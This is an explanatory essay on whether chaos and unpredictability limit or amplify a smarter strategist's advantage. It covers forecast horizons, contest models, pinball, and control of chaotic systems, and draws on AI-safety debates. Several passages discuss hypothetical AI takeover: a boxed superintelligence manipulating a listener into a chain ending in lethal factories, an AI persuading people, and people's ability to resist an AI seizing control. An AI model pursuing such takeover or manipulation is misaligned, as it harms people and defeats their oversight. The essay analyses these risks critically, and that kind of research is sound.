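# Whether Unpredictability Narrows or Widens the Advantage of a Smarter Strategist

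## What would it mean for unpredictability to help or hurt the smarter side?

Generals, traders, forecasters and governments plan for a future they can only partly foresee. Some do this better than others because they gather more information, reason more accurately or react faster. People have long disagreed about whether this advantage shrinks or grows when the world gets harder to predict. Some think it shrinks because nobody can see far enough ahead for extra intelligence to matter, while others think unpredictability favours the more capable side. The same disagreement has come up in arguments about artificial intelligence, where the smarter side would be a "superintelligence", a machine that far outperforms people at intellectual tasks.

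*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) is among the strongest statements of the levelling claim. It starts from the French mathematician Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body, and for which nothing would be uncertain. The essay replies that no real intelligence ever has such knowledge, because instruments have finite precision, computers round off, outside forces interfere, and quantum effects set a minimum error. In a chaotic system these small errors grow until the forecast is useless. After that even the most intelligent forecaster is guessing, so the system offers "diminishing returns to intelligence", however great the intelligence. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a companion page from AI Impacts, the research group that published the essay, acknowledges that intelligence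 still gives some advantage under chaos, though the benefit of adding more of it falls.

Some readers on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, argued that unpredictability widens the smarter side's advantage. One was commenting on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, an essay that used the arcade game to argue that skill has a ceiling. The commenter replied that the sensitivity that makes unstable systems hard to predict also makes them "powerful to control". If a tiny disturbance can start a storm, another at the right moment can prevent one, so someone who knows when to act can get a large effect with very little effort. The same commenter added that speed, good prediction and forceful intervention can substitute for one another. A fast enough actor can manage with crude forecasts and weak interventions because it corrects each error before it grows.

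In the forum's discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader called chaotic systems "steerable systems", and another objected that no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it. A further objection, which seems more serious for a contest, is that opponents, unlike clouds, notice what is happening to them. If they keep correcting for it quickly and repeatedly, they can undo a brilliant intervention with much less intelligence than it took to design.

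*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, another essay from the same debate, offers a reply that doesn't involve control. It points out that the levelling argument applies equally to humans, who plainly do manage to plan. So the disagreement is over how much regularity remains for a smarter side to find, and chaos theory alone does not quantify that.

### Chaos, chance and missing information

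A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. This property is called sensitive dependence. The system has no randomness and would repeat itself exactly if it started twice from exactly the same state, but nobody can measure a state exactly.

Chance in the strict sense differs from chaos because no further information about a fair die would help anyone predict the next roll. Missing information is a third kind of unpredictability. A rival's sealed bid is already fixed, and a spy who reads it knows it completely. How much the smarter side gains from better intelligence-gathering therefore depends on which kind it faces. The gain is greatest with a sealed bid, absent with a fair die, and steeply diminishing with chaos, where each further improvement helps much less than the last.

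The same event can also be chance for one side and missing information for the other. A coin toss, the pinball commenter's example, is pure luck for the person calling it, but a robot watching the coin with a high-speed camera can work out how it will land. Most of what competitors fight over is probably partly chance and partly missing information. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) places economies, societies and living things between a mechanical clock and a roll of dice, and defines predictability as the upper limit on how accurate any forecast could be. A cleverer forecaster has something to gain if today's best forecasts fall far short of that limit, but little to gain if they are already close to it, even if those forecasts are poor.

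A simple chaotic system may have predictable averages even when its path can't be predicted. This is why we can expect a northern July to be warmer than January, even though we can't forecast the weather for a particular day next July. Heninger and Johnson accept this, but add that in messier systems the averages themselves may drift unpredictably.

Predictability also varies from one moment to the next. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains that meteorologists test for it by running about 50 forecasts from almost identical starting points. The atmosphere is in a predictable state only if the forecasts stay close together. Relief agencies now send supplies before a disaster when the forecast probability passes a threshold they set in advance. Knowing when to trust a forecast is a separate skill that average accuracy can fail to measure.

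### How far ahead a better forecaster can see

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which small errors grow. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Suppose a forecaster measures the present state with an initial error δ. After a time t the error has grown to about δe^(λt). The forecast remains useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives

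T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

A sensible choice for Δ is the error at which the forecast does no better than a simple baseline, such as the historical average for that date. T is then the prediction horizon. *Predictability*, a review of the physics by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, notes that λ basically determines T and that the dependence of T on δ and Δ is "very weak".

In a system with a Lyapunov time of one day, a forecaster who measures 1,000 times more precisely than a rival can predict about 6.9 days further ahead, since ln(1,000) is about 6.9. Gaining another 6.9 days requires measuring 1,000 times more precisely again. Forecast time therefore grows only with the logarithm of precision, which is the mathematical basis for the levelling claim.

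But the formula is less friendly to that claim than it looks. If errors grow twice as fast, the better forecaster's lead in days halves. The ratio between the two horizons does not change at all, because λ cancels. Say the weaker side can tolerate an error 10 times its initial one and the stronger side an error 10,000 times its initial one. Their horizons are 2.3 and 9.2 Lyapunov times, in any chaotic system whatever. Now suppose the prize depends on knowing what will happen in five days:

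| Lyapunov time | Weaker side's horizon | Stronger side's horizon | Who can see five days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 6.9 days | 27.6 days | Both |
| 1 day | 2.3 days | 9.2 days | Only the stronger |
| 12 hours | 1.2 days | 4.6 days | Neither |

As this world gets more chaotic, the stronger side's advantage first appears and then vanishes. One half of the table therefore supports the view that unpredictability widens the advantage, and the other half supports the view that it narrows it.

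The formula is idealised because it treats the growth rate as constant. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* replaces λ with a rate that depends on the size of the error and adds up the time an error spends at each size. Large errors usually grow more slowly than tiny ones, so the true horizon is usually longer than the simple formula gives. Extending the horizon further is difficult, because each gain in precision leaves smaller errors that grow faster.

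Palmer gives an example of this, following a 1969 paper by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. If a weather model is accurate for seven days, halving the size of its grid boxes adds only 3.5 days, because errors in the newly visible detail double twice as fast as the old ones. The next halving adds 1.75 days. The total, 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + …, never passes 14 days, however powerful the computer. Palmer calls this the "real butterfly effect". Under the logarithm, by contrast, the horizon keeps growing forever. Palmer noted that, as of 2024, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion behave in the way the example assumes.

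How far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted is in dispute. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, searched for the starting conditions that would have given GraphCast, an AI weather model, its best forecasts of the weather in 2020. With those conditions, the forecasts kept practical skill for 27.5 days and some detectable skill for 33. The search relied on hindsight, because it used the weather that the forecasts were meant to predict. And when Vonich and Hakim put the improved conditions into a second AI model, the error fell by at most 21%, compared with 86% at ten days in GraphCast, so part of the improvement came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. Still, good starting conditions exist, and a clever enough forecaster might one day find them before the weather arrives.

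AI weather models already reach a longer horizon by another route. They forecast well to about nine days although they lack the real butterfly effect, and *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces both facts to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motion. In a test on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, a network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had large-scale errors that grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. It also forecast the slow variables about seven times better than a network trained on the full data. Pangu-Weather, a leading AI weather model, showed the same trade-off. The version that steps forward a day at a time had skill for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the hourly version.

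The choice of description matters for the dispute because the prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, but is inversely proportional to λ, the rate at which errors grow. A forecaster who finds a description of the world in which errors grow half as fast can predict twice as far ahead with the same instruments. However, such a description discards detail that is sometimes what the forecaster needed to know.

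### Four meanings of "advantage"

People who argue about whether unpredictability helps the smarter side often mean different things by "helps." They may mean that it raises that side's chance of winning one contest, its average payoff, its share of resources after many contests, or its chance of survival. Unpredictability can raise one of these while lowering another.

*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) describes a repeated coin toss in which a gambler's wealth rises by 50% on heads and falls by 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a gambler who gets equal numbers of heads and tails loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, average wealth has grown about 130-fold, but a gambler with exactly 50 heads has about 0.5% of the starting amount left, and only about 14% of gamblers are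 ahead. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains that the average is high because a few gamblers hold very large fortunes, while almost everyone else ends up with next to nothing. A player who refuses this bet has a lower expected payoff than those who accept it, but finishes richer than about six in seven of them.

Compounding can also turn a small lead into dominance. Ordinary luck could easily hide a 2% difference in growth in any one round. But if two firms start equal and one grows 2% faster each round, after 100 rounds it has 7.2 times as much as the other and 88% of the total.

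A strategy can win most contests and have higher expected wealth than its rival, yet be unlikely to survive. Suppose a fund has a 90% chance each year of tripling its money and a 10% chance of losing all of it, while a cautious rival earns a steady 5%. The fund wins nine out of ten single-year contests on average, and its expected wealth multiplies by 2.7 every year, but its chance of still existing after 20 years is 12%.

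### The simplest levelling model

The levelling claim can be modelled as a contest in which each side's score in a round is its skill plus random noise, and the higher score wins. Each side's noise is drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The idea goes back to Thurstone in 1927 and applies beyond contests. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) presents it as a model of players whose performance varies around their ability, and *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives the same formula for comparing stimuli such as sounds.

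Call the gap in skill d. The difference between the two scores is then d on average. Independent variances add, so that difference has a standard deviation of σ√2. The stronger side wins with probability

Φ(d/(σ√2)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. Over n rounds the skill gap adds up to nd, while the noise in the total grows only by the square root of n. For d = 1, the stronger side's chances are:

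| Noise σ | One round | Total of 25 rounds | Total of 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 56% | 76% | 92% |
| 20 | 51% | 57% | 64% |

In this model, more noise moves the odds of winning a single round closer to even, as those who think unpredictability levels the contest would expect. Playing more rounds can restore the stronger side's odds, but five times the noise requires 25 times as many rounds. The stronger side's average lead in points stays at d however much noise there is, so if the payoff is the score itself, noise doesn't reduce the average advantage.

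Sport illustrates how much upsets can reduce a stronger side's advantage. In *Randomness in Competitions*, Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues (2012) found that the team lower in the standings won 44% of about 163,000 major-league baseball games. If the best of 64 teams faced that upset rate in every round of a knockout, it would win the tournament about 3% of the time, compared with 1.6% if the winner were drawn at random. A league favors strong teams much more, and the weakest team's chance of winning becomes exponentially small as the league grows. But Ben-Naim and colleagues calculate that the number of games has to grow with the cube of the number of teams to ensure that the best team comes first. A decisive war is much more like a knockout than a league.

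The model implicitly assumes that neither side can influence, shrink or exploit the noise. Real competitors try to do all three by steering events, forecasting better or reacting sooner, and picking their moments or choosing how much risk to run. Some of these efforts help less than one might expect. If the stronger side cuts its own noise from 5 to 1 while its rival's stays at 5, its chance of winning a single round rises only from 56% to 58%, because the rival can still get lucky. It also matters whether the two sides' noise is independent. A storm that takes the same number of points from both armies leaves the difference between their scores unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the stronger side's advantage.

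More importantly, the skill gap d may depend on the noise σ. If the gap stays fixed as the noise rises, the stronger side's chance of winning falls toward a half. If the gap grows in proportion to the noise, as it might for a trader who earns more when prices swing more, the chance stays the same and the average lead grows. If the gap grows faster than the noise, unpredictability widens the advantage on both measures. The mathematics doesn't determine which case applies to storms, markets or wars.

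## Does chaos set a ceiling on what any intelligence can achieve?

If chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict, it may also limit how much anyone can achieve by being clever. AI Impacts discusses this in terms of headroom, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. Tic-tac-toe has almost none, because nearly everyone learns as a child how to force a draw. Chess turned out to have a lot, and machines have played it better than the best human since 1997. AI Impacts gives pinball as an example of a task so hard that no player, however intelligent, can plan well, so a genius would have little advantage. The group cares about headroom because it affects how well people could resist an AI that tried to take control from them.

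### The pinball argument

Jeffrey Heninger argues for a low ceiling in *You can't predict a game of pinball*. He reduces the game to three round disks near the top of the table, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from its neighbours. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible, but can't touch it while it is there.

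Two balls approach a disk of radius R on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at angles that differ by at least d/R. The bounce doubles that difference, so their paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. After crossing the gap L to the next disk, the balls are at least 2Ld/R apart. With L = 5 cm and R = 2 cm, that is at least five times the original distance, and glancing hits make it grow faster.

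After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², which is about 244 million. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the diameter of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the next disk in the centre may miss it altogether. Heninger's argument then runs like this:

1. The error in the ball's position grows at least fivefold with every bounce.
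2. Nobody can place or measure the ball more precisely than the width of an atom.
3. So nobody can predict its path for more than 12 bounces.
4. Without predicting what will happen, nobody can plan a strategy that works consistently.
5. So skill has a ceiling wherever it depends on a chaotic system.

The fivefold growth follows from sound geometry, but the atomic limit is less well supported. Heninger appeals to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the rule in quantum mechanics that fixing an object's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain. For something as heavy as a steel ball, this trade-off matters only at much smaller errors than he suggests. An 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second could in theory start with an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. Even so, the extra precision would let the player predict only about ten more bounces.

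A bigger problem is that the calculation gives the limit on prediction but doesn't show how close humans are to it. Suppose the best human can launch the ball with an error of a tenth of a millimetre. That error grows larger than the disks by the fourth bounce, while an atom-sized error does so by the twelfth. A player with atomic precision could therefore foresee 11 bounces, and the human only three. The gain is small relative to the millionfold increase in precision, but the better player still sees nearly four times as far.

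### Must a good player predict the ball?

Heninger explains that some people are much better at pinball than others because they avoid the parts of the table where the ball's motion is chaotic. Professionals catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it carefully at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. He takes this as support for his view, since people who can't get better at handling chaos do best to build their skills where the world is more predictable.

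The LessWrong commenter who defended control drew the opposite lesson from the same fact. Heninger's 12-bounce limit describes a ball with no player, so if professionals score by keeping the ball out of the chaotic region, it does not cap their scores. The commenter said the best players can keep going for days and are limited mainly by fatigue. The commenter also pointed out that Heninger would have reached the same conclusion if his calculation had come out at 120 bounces, or 1,200.

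Consistent success does not always require predicting a chaotic system. Suppose a player can pull either of two levers. One starts a chaotic machine that nobody can predict even a moment ahead, and the other always gives the largest possible prize. The best strategy is to pull the second lever every time, which requires no knowledge of the machine.

Success doesn't always require a reliable forecast of the outcome. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who say that poker and warfare are highly uncertain but still reward skill, because the best moves reliably improve the chances of success.

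Chaos still limits a pinball player who has to send the ball among the disks, where they can't touch it and will soon lose track of it. Avoiding the disks also depends on the table having a ramp. Heninger mentions in a footnote that some ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and guesses that designers do this to bring the chaos back. A rival could do the same. A weaker side that expects to lose a predictable contest has good reason to move it somewhere neither side can predict what will happen. The stronger side therefore benefits from avoiding chaos only if it has some say over where the contest takes place.

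The commenter's point about controlling unstable systems applies to pinball too. If the player could nudge the ball after every bounce, an error of a tenth of a millimetre would grow to only about half a millimetre before the next correction. The player could then keep the ball among the disks indefinitely by predicting one bounce ahead instead of 12. This would be a different game with the same geometry, because Heninger's player has no way to reach the ball. The player would also have to keep nudging the ball. AI Impacts similarly concedes that the weather is partially controllable by methods such as cloud seeding, provided that someone adjusts the inputs daily as the uncertainty grows.

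Responding to an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman about short and long time horizons, AI Impacts says that chaos does not necessarily reduce the skill required for the best possible result. When exact prediction fails, people rely on rules of thumb, and it is hard to find good ones and learn how to use them. Chaos reduces only the benefit of adding more intelligence, so a side that has found good rules can still have a large advantage over one that hasn't.

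### What is a distant forecast worth?

Even a planner who can neither steer nor avoid events may not need to see far ahead. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, built an economic model of when long-range forecasts are worth having.

The model fits a firm that sets its output every year. Each year has an ideal output, θ, which depends on prices the firm can't influence. If the firm produces X, it loses ½(X − θ)². It also pays ½α times the square of any change from last year's output, where α measures how costly it is to adjust. Because the change is squared, one large jump costs more than several small steps to the same output, which favours long-range forecasts because they let the firm start adjusting early. Every year the firm receives new forecasts for all future years, and the accuracy of each forecast depends on how far ahead that year is.

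The firm's best choice is a weighted average of its current output and its expectations of the ideal output in this year and every later one. The weight on an expectation shrinks by a constant factor, aβ, for each extra year ahead. Here β is the discount factor, the value of next year's money relative to this year's, and a is the weight on current output. That weight rises from 0 when adjustment is free towards 1 when it is prohibitively expensive. With β = 0.95, the formula gives these weights, as a share of the weight on the present year:

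| Adjustment cost α | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 55% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 71% | 18% | 3.2% |

Millner and Heyen consider α = 3 already fairly large, because at that value the firm adjusts to less than a tenth of the variability in its ideal output. Even then, the firm's expectation for ten years ahead has almost no effect on what it does now.

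These weights don't determine the value of a better forecast on their own, because the distant future is also more uncertain, so a forecast of it has more uncertainty to remove. When Millner and Heyen valued slight improvements at each range separately, improvements to long-range forecasts were often worth more. But a good forecast at one range reduces the need for a good forecast at another. To account for this, they imagined a decision-maker dividing a fixed amount of accuracy among all ranges. Most of it went to forecasts one to four periods ahead, and very little went to forecasts more than ten periods ahead, even when adjustment was very costly. In nine years, the firm will have a fresh short-range forecast of a year that is now ten years away, and it can still act on that forecast.

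Unlike the firm, a farmer needs a good forecast at sowing time. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) explains that the farmer can't change crops two months later if the weather disappoints. An army that has committed its last reserves is more like the farmer than the firm. The model also leaves out rivals and assumes that the loss from a mistake depends only on the mistake's size, so it is of little use for situations where the same mistake is harmless one year and fatal the next.

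The result supports both sides of the dispute about intelligence. Chaos prevents distant forecasts, but an actor who can keep adjusting easily loses little without them, so their loss doesn't cap what that actor can achieve. For the same reason, an actor whose advantage is forecasting further ahead gains little over a rival who forecasts only a short way ahead and adjusts just as easily.

### Are humans already near the ceiling?

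Heninger argues that chaos sets a ceiling on what any intelligence can achieve. One essay in this debate objected that the argument seems to prove too much, because it would also count against human achievement. Taken literally, the objection misses his claim, since humans could already be close to the ceiling. But as the essay points out, his argument then needs the extra premise that people have already found most of the regularities worth finding. This premise is hard to establish, because anyone defending it has to explain why the same reasoning would have been wrong in 1800, and why it leaves room for the progress people still expect. The essay shifts the burden of proof but doesn't show that much regularity remains to be found, and the amount may differ from task to task.

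The same gap appears in earlier versions of the limits argument. As Sotala summarises them, Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016) argue that extra intelligence brings little benefit beyond a certain point, because a planner in an unpredictable environment needs exponentially more resources to evaluate a vastly growing number of possibilities. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but replies that this doesn't mean humans are anywhere near them.

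Sotala's evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest on world events led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its best participants, the "superforecasters", predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. Some spent only a few hours a day forecasting, across many questions, so Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others did. They predicted three times as far ahead without an exponential increase in effort. Sotala also notes that the accuracy of such forecasts falls towards chance three to five years out.

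In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, Guinn (2020) tried to measure how quickly the returns diminish. One test used a chaotic rule in which each number is the square of the previous one minus 1.9. With an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰, a forecast lasted 49 steps. Making the initial measurement a million times more accurate extended the forecast to 74 steps, about 1.5 times as far.

Guinn's other test was about branching possibilities, which are closer to what worried Anderson and Lawrence. Guinn had the chess program Stockfish choose moves in 100 half-played games, repeatedly doubling the number of positions it could examine. Beyond about half a million positions, each doubling changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time.

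The chess test is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it looks. Guinn judged the moves against Stockfish's own deepest search, so the test couldn't detect better moves that Stockfish undervalued. Such moves evidently existed, because Guinn also reports that AlphaZero, a program built on neural networks, decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. Guinn replies that neural networks also level off, when additional training or layers stop helping. But that plateau is specific to one method, and a smarter competitor may find a different method. The limit in the chaotic rule, however, applies to every method that starts from the same measurements.

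Forecasters once had a lot of room to improve even at predicting the weather, the standard example of chaos. According to the American Economic Association, five-day weather forecasts in 2021 were as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980. Much of that gain came from better observations and faster computers, so a cleverer forecaster in 1980 with the same equipment as everyone else would have achieved only part of it.

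AI Impacts suspects that chaos sets a fairly low ceiling on persuasion. Chaos in nerve cells typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second, so even the most accurate possible copy of a chaotic brain would soon stop matching the original. A superintelligence therefore could not test thousands of remarks on a simulated listener and pick the one certain to work. But salespeople and propagandists rely on what tends to move people, not on exact predictions of one listener, and a smarter persuader might understand those tendencies much better. AI Impacts suggested looking at the most effective brainwashing that humans have managed as an obvious check, but had not done so when it published the page in 2023.

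### What the mathematics rules out

AI Impacts begins with a story people sometimes tell about a superintelligence shut in a box. The superintelligence makes a remark that slightly changes the listener's tone of voice in their next conversation. This starts a chain of events, too intricate for any human to follow, that ends with tiny factories able to kill everyone. Chaos rules this out as a plan, because the remark's effects would have to pass through a long series of unpredictable events with no later intervention to correct their course.

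Chaos puts a mathematical limit on prediction only when errors grow exponentially, the first measurement is imperfect, and nobody corrects the system's course along the way. Under those conditions, the exact path soon becomes unpredictable, and no amount of intelligence changes this. It does not follow that chaos limits a planner who can keep intervening or who can reach the same goal by a more predictable route.

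A ceiling on performance also doesn't limit how often the better side wins. Guinn expects superintelligent machines to be only modestly better than people at predicting and planning. But Guinn estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never plays a worse one, would win 60–70% of games. Both players could be close to the best possible play, and the slightly better one would still win most games.

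## How can tiny corrections control a chaotic system?

A person balancing a stick on one palm is controlling an unstable system. Any lean grows exponentially, so nobody could keep the stick up by planning a minute of hand movements in advance. But the person only has to notice each lean and move their hand to correct it before it gets large. This is feedback control, which means repeatedly observing a system and correcting its deviations from the target. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016) uses the stick as a standard example.

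Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), three physicists at the University of Maryland, showed in *Controlling Chaos* that feedback can also control chaotic systems, using only tiny changes to one setting, such as a voltage or a magnetic field. The more obvious approach was to remove unwanted chaos with a large change. Their result supports the LessWrong commenter's view that unstable systems are powerful to control. Ott and Spano (1995), in a later article also called *Controlling Chaos*, described this property of chaos as a paradox.

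### The Ott–Grebogi–Yorke method

A chaotic system contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits. These are repeating paths that the system would follow for ever if placed exactly on one, but leaves after the slightest disturbance. Left alone, it drifts close to one of these orbits, follows it for a while, then leaves and comes close to another. The method takes advantage of these visits:

1. Record the system's state once per cycle, and look for a state that is followed by itself. This is a fixed point, and it marks an orbit that repeats every cycle.
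2. Leave the system alone until it happens to pass close to that point.
3. Linearise, which means treating the system's behaviour near the point as a simple proportional rule. The record shows how fast small errors grow or shrink in each direction, and how far the point moves when the setting changes.
4. Change the setting slightly, so that the next state lands on the stable direction, along which the system approaches the point without help.
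5. Measure again and repeat every cycle. If something knocks the system far away, return the setting to normal and wait for the next visit.

The stable direction is easiest to picture on a horse's saddle. A marble placed on the line from front to back rolls towards the middle, but if it is slightly to one side it falls off. The controller only has to correct the sideways error. Ott and colleagues give the size of the correction as

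δp = [λ/(λ − 1)] × (e/g).

Here δp is the change in the setting, λ is the factor by which a sideways error grows each cycle, e is the current sideways error, and g is how far sideways the fixed point moves per unit change in the setting. An experimenter can estimate all of these from past measurements without knowing the system's equations.

Ott and colleagues wrote that chaos "can be a great advantage" to a controller. When a system already repeats steadily, small changes alter its motion only slightly. A chaotic system has many orbits, so the controller can pick the one that performs best, then switch to another without rebuilding the system.

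### A worked example

The logistic map is a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

x → r·x(1 − x).

Biologists use the logistic map as a simple model of an animal population, with x as the population's size relative to its maximum and r as its growth rate. At r = 3.9 the map is chaotic. *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (Akhmet, Fen and Kashkynbayev, 2017) notes that the map has periodic orbits of every length in the chaotic range of r between 3.84 and 4. A controller therefore has many orbits to choose from.

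The simplest is the fixed point, where x = 3.9x(1 − x). This gives x = 1 − 1/3.9, or 0.7436. The slope of the rule there is −1.9, so a small deviation switches sides and grows by a factor of 1.9 at every step. Raising r by δr raises the next value by x(1 − x)δr, which is 0.1907δr at the fixed point. The next deviation is therefore about

−1.9(x − 0.7436) + 0.1907δr.

Setting this to zero gives the correction:

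δr = 9.97(x − 0.7436).

This one-dimensional map has no stable direction to aim for, so the correction aims straight at the fixed point. If r can change by at most 0.05, or about 1.3%, the controller can cancel only deviations of up to 0.005. It has to wait until x falls in that narrow window. Suppose x has just arrived at 0.7476:

| Step | x with r fixed at 3.9 | x with corrections |
|---|---|---|
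| 0 | 0.7476 | 0.7476 |
| 1 | 0.7359 | 0.7434 |
| 2 | 0.7580 | 0.7436 |
| 3 | 0.7155 | 0.7436 |
| 4 | 0.7939 | 0.7436 |
| 5 | 0.6381 | 0.7436 |
| 6 | 0.9006 | 0.7436 |
| 7 | 0.3492 | 0.7436 |

Without control, the deviation roughly doubles each step until x varies across most of its range. The first correction raises r by 0.04, and the next is smaller than 0.002. The corrections then shrink almost to zero because the system needs no force to stay on its own orbit.

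A controller that uses such small corrections has to wait for x to land in the window. If x spent equal time at every value between 0 and 1, this would happen about once in 100 steps. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) shows that in one-dimensional maps like this the average wait is inversely proportional to the largest correction allowed, so a controller limited to corrections a tenth as large waits ten times longer. The wait grows faster in two dimensions, and for the two-dimensional map on which Ott and colleagues tested their method, their formula gives a wait about 15 times longer for the same reduction.

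### Feedback that needs no model of the orbit

The physicist Kęstutis Pyragas proposed a simpler method in 1992. As Pyragas (2012) recalls in *A twenty-year review of time-delay feedback control and recent developments*, it adds a signal

K[y(t − τ) − y(t)]

to the system. Here y(t) is a measurement of the system now, y(t − τ) is the same measurement a time τ earlier, and K is the strength of the feedback. The user sets τ to the period of the desired orbit. When the system is on that orbit, the two measurements are equal and the signal vanishes. When it strays, the difference between them pushes it back. The user has to know how long the orbit takes but not where it lies, and can find K by trial.

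De Sousa Vieira and Lichtenberg, in *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos*, analysed a version of this method on the logistic map that adds K times the latest change in x to the next value. At r = 3.9, their formula allows any K between 0.45 and 1. But even with the best K, the error shrinks by only about 30% a step, while the Ott–Grebogi–Yorke correction removes nearly all of it in one step. This version fails for every K if the growth factor is above 3. If deviations grew by a factor of 1.9 without switching sides, no K would work. Pyragas discusses the general form of that restriction, known as the odd number limitation.

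Delayed feedback therefore requires very little knowledge of the system, but it works more slowly and offers less choice of orbits. An electronic circuit can apply it without a computer, so it suits systems that change too fast for a computer to analyse each cycle. Where it works, a much cleverer controller gains little beyond settling the system sooner.

Machine learning is another way to avoid analysing the system by hand. Flake, Sun and Lee (1993), in *Exploiting Chaos to Control the Future*, trained one neural network to imitate an unknown system and a second to find an unstable fixed point and drive the system to it. They objected that the Ott–Grebogi–Yorke method depends on a linear approximation and considerable knowledge of the system. Their approach doesn't need that knowledge, but it requires collecting training data.

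### Using sensitivity to reach a distant state

A controller can use chaos to bring the system close to the target sooner than waiting would. *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990) introduced this method, called targeting. A tiny perturbation soon has a large effect, so a controller who can calculate that effect can choose the perturbation that leads to the desired state.

Suppose x in the logistic map is 0.3 and the target is again 0.7436. If r stays at 3.9, x will be 0.579 after eight steps. If the controller lowers r to 3.8893 for the first step only, x will be 0.7438 after eight steps. Changing r by less than 0.3% for one step has brought the system into the window where ordinary feedback can hold it.

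*Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992) describes a simulated system that would typically take 10¹⁰ time units to come near a chosen state by itself, but took about 10 with targeting. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reported the first experimental confirmation that targeting works. Kostelich, Grebogi and colleagues (1993) extended targeting to a mechanical system described by four variables, with errors growing in two directions.

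The exponential growth that limits prediction helps with targeting, because small nudges grow too. If errors double every step, a nudge of one thousandth becomes as large as the whole system in about ten steps, and a nudge of one millionth takes only ten steps more. But errors in the nudge and in the starting measurement grow just as fast. In the example above, r has to be within about 0.0003 of the right value, and the controller has to know the starting x to within about 0.00004. To choose a nudge that reaches its target in eight steps, the controller has to be able to forecast eight steps ahead. So the LessWrong reader who said that control can't outrun prediction was right in this case, and a better forecaster has an advantage. Making further small corrections on the way reduces the precision needed.

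Spaceflight is the best-known use of this idea. NASA launched the spacecraft ISEE-3 in 1978 to watch the Sun from L1, a point between the Earth and the Sun where their gravity and the craft's motion balance. In the 1980s, before physicists had a theory of targeting, its flight controllers used small engine burns and several close passes by the Moon to send it to a comet. It arrived in September 1985, becoming the first spacecraft to visit one. A small change in speed at the right place could alter the rest of the route because the motion of a craft pulled by several bodies is so sensitive to such changes.

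In *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point*, Slíz, Süli and Kovács (2015) describe how mission designers later turned this into a method, mapping the paths that lead naturally towards and away from such balance points and using them to plan routes that need little fuel. Genesis was the first spacecraft whose whole orbit they designed this way. The drawback of the same instability is that a craft at L1 drifts off over about 23 days and needs regular corrections.

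Slíz and colleagues also simulated a craft near L5, a balance point that forms a triangle with the Earth and the Moon. The Sun's pull makes motion there chaotic, and without control the craft left after about 300 days. They couldn't use the Ott–Grebogi–Yorke method directly, because the only settings in their equations were the masses of the Earth, Moon and Sun, which can't be adjusted. Instead, they kept the craft near L5 with a weak thrust lasting 30 days, applied well before it would have escaped. They found the right thrust by running dozens of tests, which is easier in a simulation than with a real spacecraft or a real opponent.

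### Early laboratory tests

William Ditto's team ran the first experimental test of the Ott–Grebogi–Yorke method in 1990. According to Boccaletti and colleagues, the team clamped the base of a magnetic metal ribbon 10 cm long and 0.025 mm thick. The ribbon's stiffness changes with the magnetic field around it, and a field oscillating 0.85 times a second made it sway chaotically. After studying 2,350 readings of the ribbon's position, the team began adjusting the steady part of the field once per cycle.

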